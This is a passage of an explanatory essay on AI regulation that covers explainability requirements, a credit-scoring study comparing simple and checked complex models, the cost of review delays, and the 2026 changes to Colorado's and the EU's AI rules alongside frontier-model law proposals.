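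The GDPR is an imperfect guide to AI rules. It applied to almost every app that handled Europeans' personal data, whereas the AI Act's main duties cover a small share of AI systems, many of which cost far more to build than a phone app. The GDPR also not only raised costs but reduced advertising income. The part of the study most likely to apply to AI is the mechanism, in which a fixed cost discourages experiments whose value nobody can predict.

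### Must an algorithm be explainable?

Some campaigners want to ban algorithms from important decisions unless people can fully understand them. New and Castro object that such a rule would make decisions worse, because the most accurate models are usually the hardest to explain. They cite Deep Patient, a system at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York that predicted diseases much better than other methods, although its developers could not say how. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that there is often no such trade-off for structured records such as criminal histories, where simple models can be about as accurate as complex ones.

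Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, turned the question into a mathematical model. A lender builds a credit score, and a regulator wants something slightly different from what the lender wants, such as a smaller gap between the approval rates of two groups. The lender's model is too complex for the regulator to read. The regulator can respond in two ways:

- **Require a simple model.** The lender may use only a few variables, so the regulator can see and control everything. The predictions get worse.
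- **Check a complex model.** The lender may use any model, but the regulator sees a short summary of how the scores relate to a few variables, and sets limits on that summary.

Under the second policy, each score has two parts:

final score = part the summary captures (set by the regulator) + remainder (chosen by the lender)

The simple model falls short of the regulator's ideal score wherever a few variables cannot capture that score, whereas the checked model falls short only where they cannot capture the difference between the regulator's ideal and the lender's. Suppose the regulator and the lender want nearly the same score, built from hundreds of variables, and disagree only about how heavily to penalise gaps in employment. The disagreement is simple even though the score is complicated, so a check on employment gaps resolves it without making the predictions much worse. If their aims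 differ greatly across hundreds of variables, no short summary will reveal the problem, and the simple model is safer.

The choice of summary also matters. A general summary lists the variables that best describe the scores overall, while a targeted one lists those most closely related to the regulator's concern. Blattner and colleagues tested both on credit records, using a complex model trained on data from more than 200,000 borrowers, with over 500 variables.

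| Policy | Gap in approval rates between non-minority and minority applicants |
|---|---|
| Complex model, no regulation | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model only | 3.5 percentage points |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 percentage points |
| Complex model, targeted summary | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse, so the targeted check was better for both lender and regulator. The research simulated these policies on real records, and no actual lender was trying to evade them. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI tools, and a Stanford institute helped fund the work.

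The result depends on the regulator knowing what to look for. A targeted check for racial disparities would pass the benefits program that misreads four-weekly pay, but if the program were simple, someone reading its rules might notice the fault. In the model, only the regulator uses explanations. A refused applicant may also want to know the reason so they can contest the refusal, and a statistical summary of everybody's scores would not provide it. Blattner and colleagues therefore give a good reason not to ban all complex models, but that does not justify denying people explanations of their own cases.

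### Delay and double standards

Regulation can also do harm by keeping a better system out of use. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 300 claims a year and a new program would wrongly refuse 200. A six-month review then causes about 50 extra wrong refusals. It is still worthwhile, if the aim is to minimise errors, when

chance of finding a serious fault × errors the fault would have caused > errors caused by waiting

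If a hidden fault would cause 1,000 wrong refusals before anyone noticed, a review needs more than a 5% chance of finding it to justify the delay. Opponents of regulation tend to leave out the harm a review could prevent, and supporters tend to leave out the harm the delay causes. The argument against delay is strongest where someone has already shown that the machine does better than people, as Waymo has on city streets, and weakest where the only evidence is the seller's claim. Releasing a system in stages reduces both harms, because some people benefit early and a fault affects fewer people.

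New and Castro also accuse regulators of a double standard. Taxi drivers do not have to report why they passed someone by, and employers do not have to publish notes on every CV they reject, although research has found racial discrimination by both. If only automated decisions need an explanation, a company can avoid the rule by having people decide instead, and they may be more biased. Some New York employers did step back from hiring tools after the city's audit law, though nobody knows whether their applicants fared worse.

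There are reasons to treat hiring software differently from human recruiters. A faulty tool can affect every employer that rents it, while a prejudiced recruiter affects one pile of applications, and New and Castro accept that scale justifies closer scrutiny. Running 1,000 test CVs through a program is also cheaper than having a recruiter read them. But neither reason justifies ignoring the recruiter. A law could require large employers to publish selection rates by group however they choose their staff, and require extra tests of any software they use. That would remove most of the incentive to switch back to human recruiters, but it would mean more paperwork for employers who use no algorithms.

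### Why Colorado and the EU retreated in 2026

In 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI act with a narrower one, weeks before the original was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which have not taken effect either. Because neither set of rules had been in force, these retreats do not show that such laws fail in practice, though opponents of regulation might take them as proof.

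In Colorado the pressure was largely political. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing worries about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws. These led to a bipartisan committee that recommended the new text. The governor had doubted the old act since signing it. Thierer noted, in the version of his testimony on R Street's website, that the governor had even asked Congress to override state laws like Colorado's. A lack of standards explains less of the change here, because the old act let companies show reasonable care by following NIST's existing risk framework.

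The new act is also stricter in places. Goodwin points out that it removes exemptions for banks and narrows those for healthcare organisations. It also covers any system that plays more than a trivial part in a decision, while the old act covered only those that played a "substantial" part.

Missing standards were a real obstacle in Europe. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reported in July that the draft standard on risk management was still out for public consultation. Those on bias and data quality would not reach that stage until September, a month after the rules were originally due to start. Companies would have had to comply without knowing what the rules required of them. Industry was also lobbying, and DIGITALEUROPE had asked for a postponement. The missing standards and the lobbying can both explain the delay, since lobbying is more effective when the complaint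 is accurate. Many of the people Hacker and colleagues interviewed supported the Act's aims but objected to the lack of guidance.

Rules for frontier models advanced during the same months, even though they had a worse shortage of standards. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, published in June 2026, depends on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Illinois passed its audit law anyway. Legislators were probably more willing to act on frontier models because the feared harm is larger and the cost falls on a handful of rich companies, whereas Europe's high-risk rules affect many ordinary employers and lenders.

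The year's incidents with AI agents added urgency, but they cannot explain the whole trend, because California had passed its frontier safety law, SB 53, in 2025. Some developers were also asking for rules. Anthropic published a proposal eight days after OpenAI's. It would let the government block or reverse releases that fail the tests, a power OpenAI's proposal does not give its evaluator. Companies may support a law because they fear the technology, because they expect to shape the rules, or both. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal defines safety narrowly as catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, privacy and fraud. OpenAI's proposal would also override state laws on frontier safety, and Khan warns that this could remove working rules years before the federal replacement is ready.

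### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Several of these disagreements are about facts, and both sides make confident claims that the evidence does not yet support. Researchers could measure what share of AI systems Europe's rules cover, what companies spend on complying with those rules, how much accuracy a simple model loses in a particular field, and how often agencies use their existing powers against faulty algorithms. They could also study whether employers who abandon hiring tools then choose candidates more or less fairly.

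Even perfect data would not settle other disagreements. Suppose everyone accepts that an algorithm for deciding benefit claims would wrongly refuse 200 people a year, all of them paid every four weeks, and that caseworkers wrongly refuse 300 people a year from across the population. Someone who wants the fewest errors will choose the algorithm, while someone who thinks no single group should bear all the errors will keep the caseworkers. People can also agree on how much accuracy is lost by making decisions explainable, yet disagree about whether a refused applicant is entitled to an explanation. With frontier models, they can agree that a disaster is very unlikely but disagree about whether a company may impose even that risk on people who never accepted it.

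While researchers gather the evidence, people also have to bear errors, either the system's if it is released early or officials' if it is held back. A government can sometimes shift that burden to others, though not when the error causes an injury on the road. If the benefits office kept paying disputed claims until it had checked them, taxpayers would bear the cost, including some payments the office could never recover.
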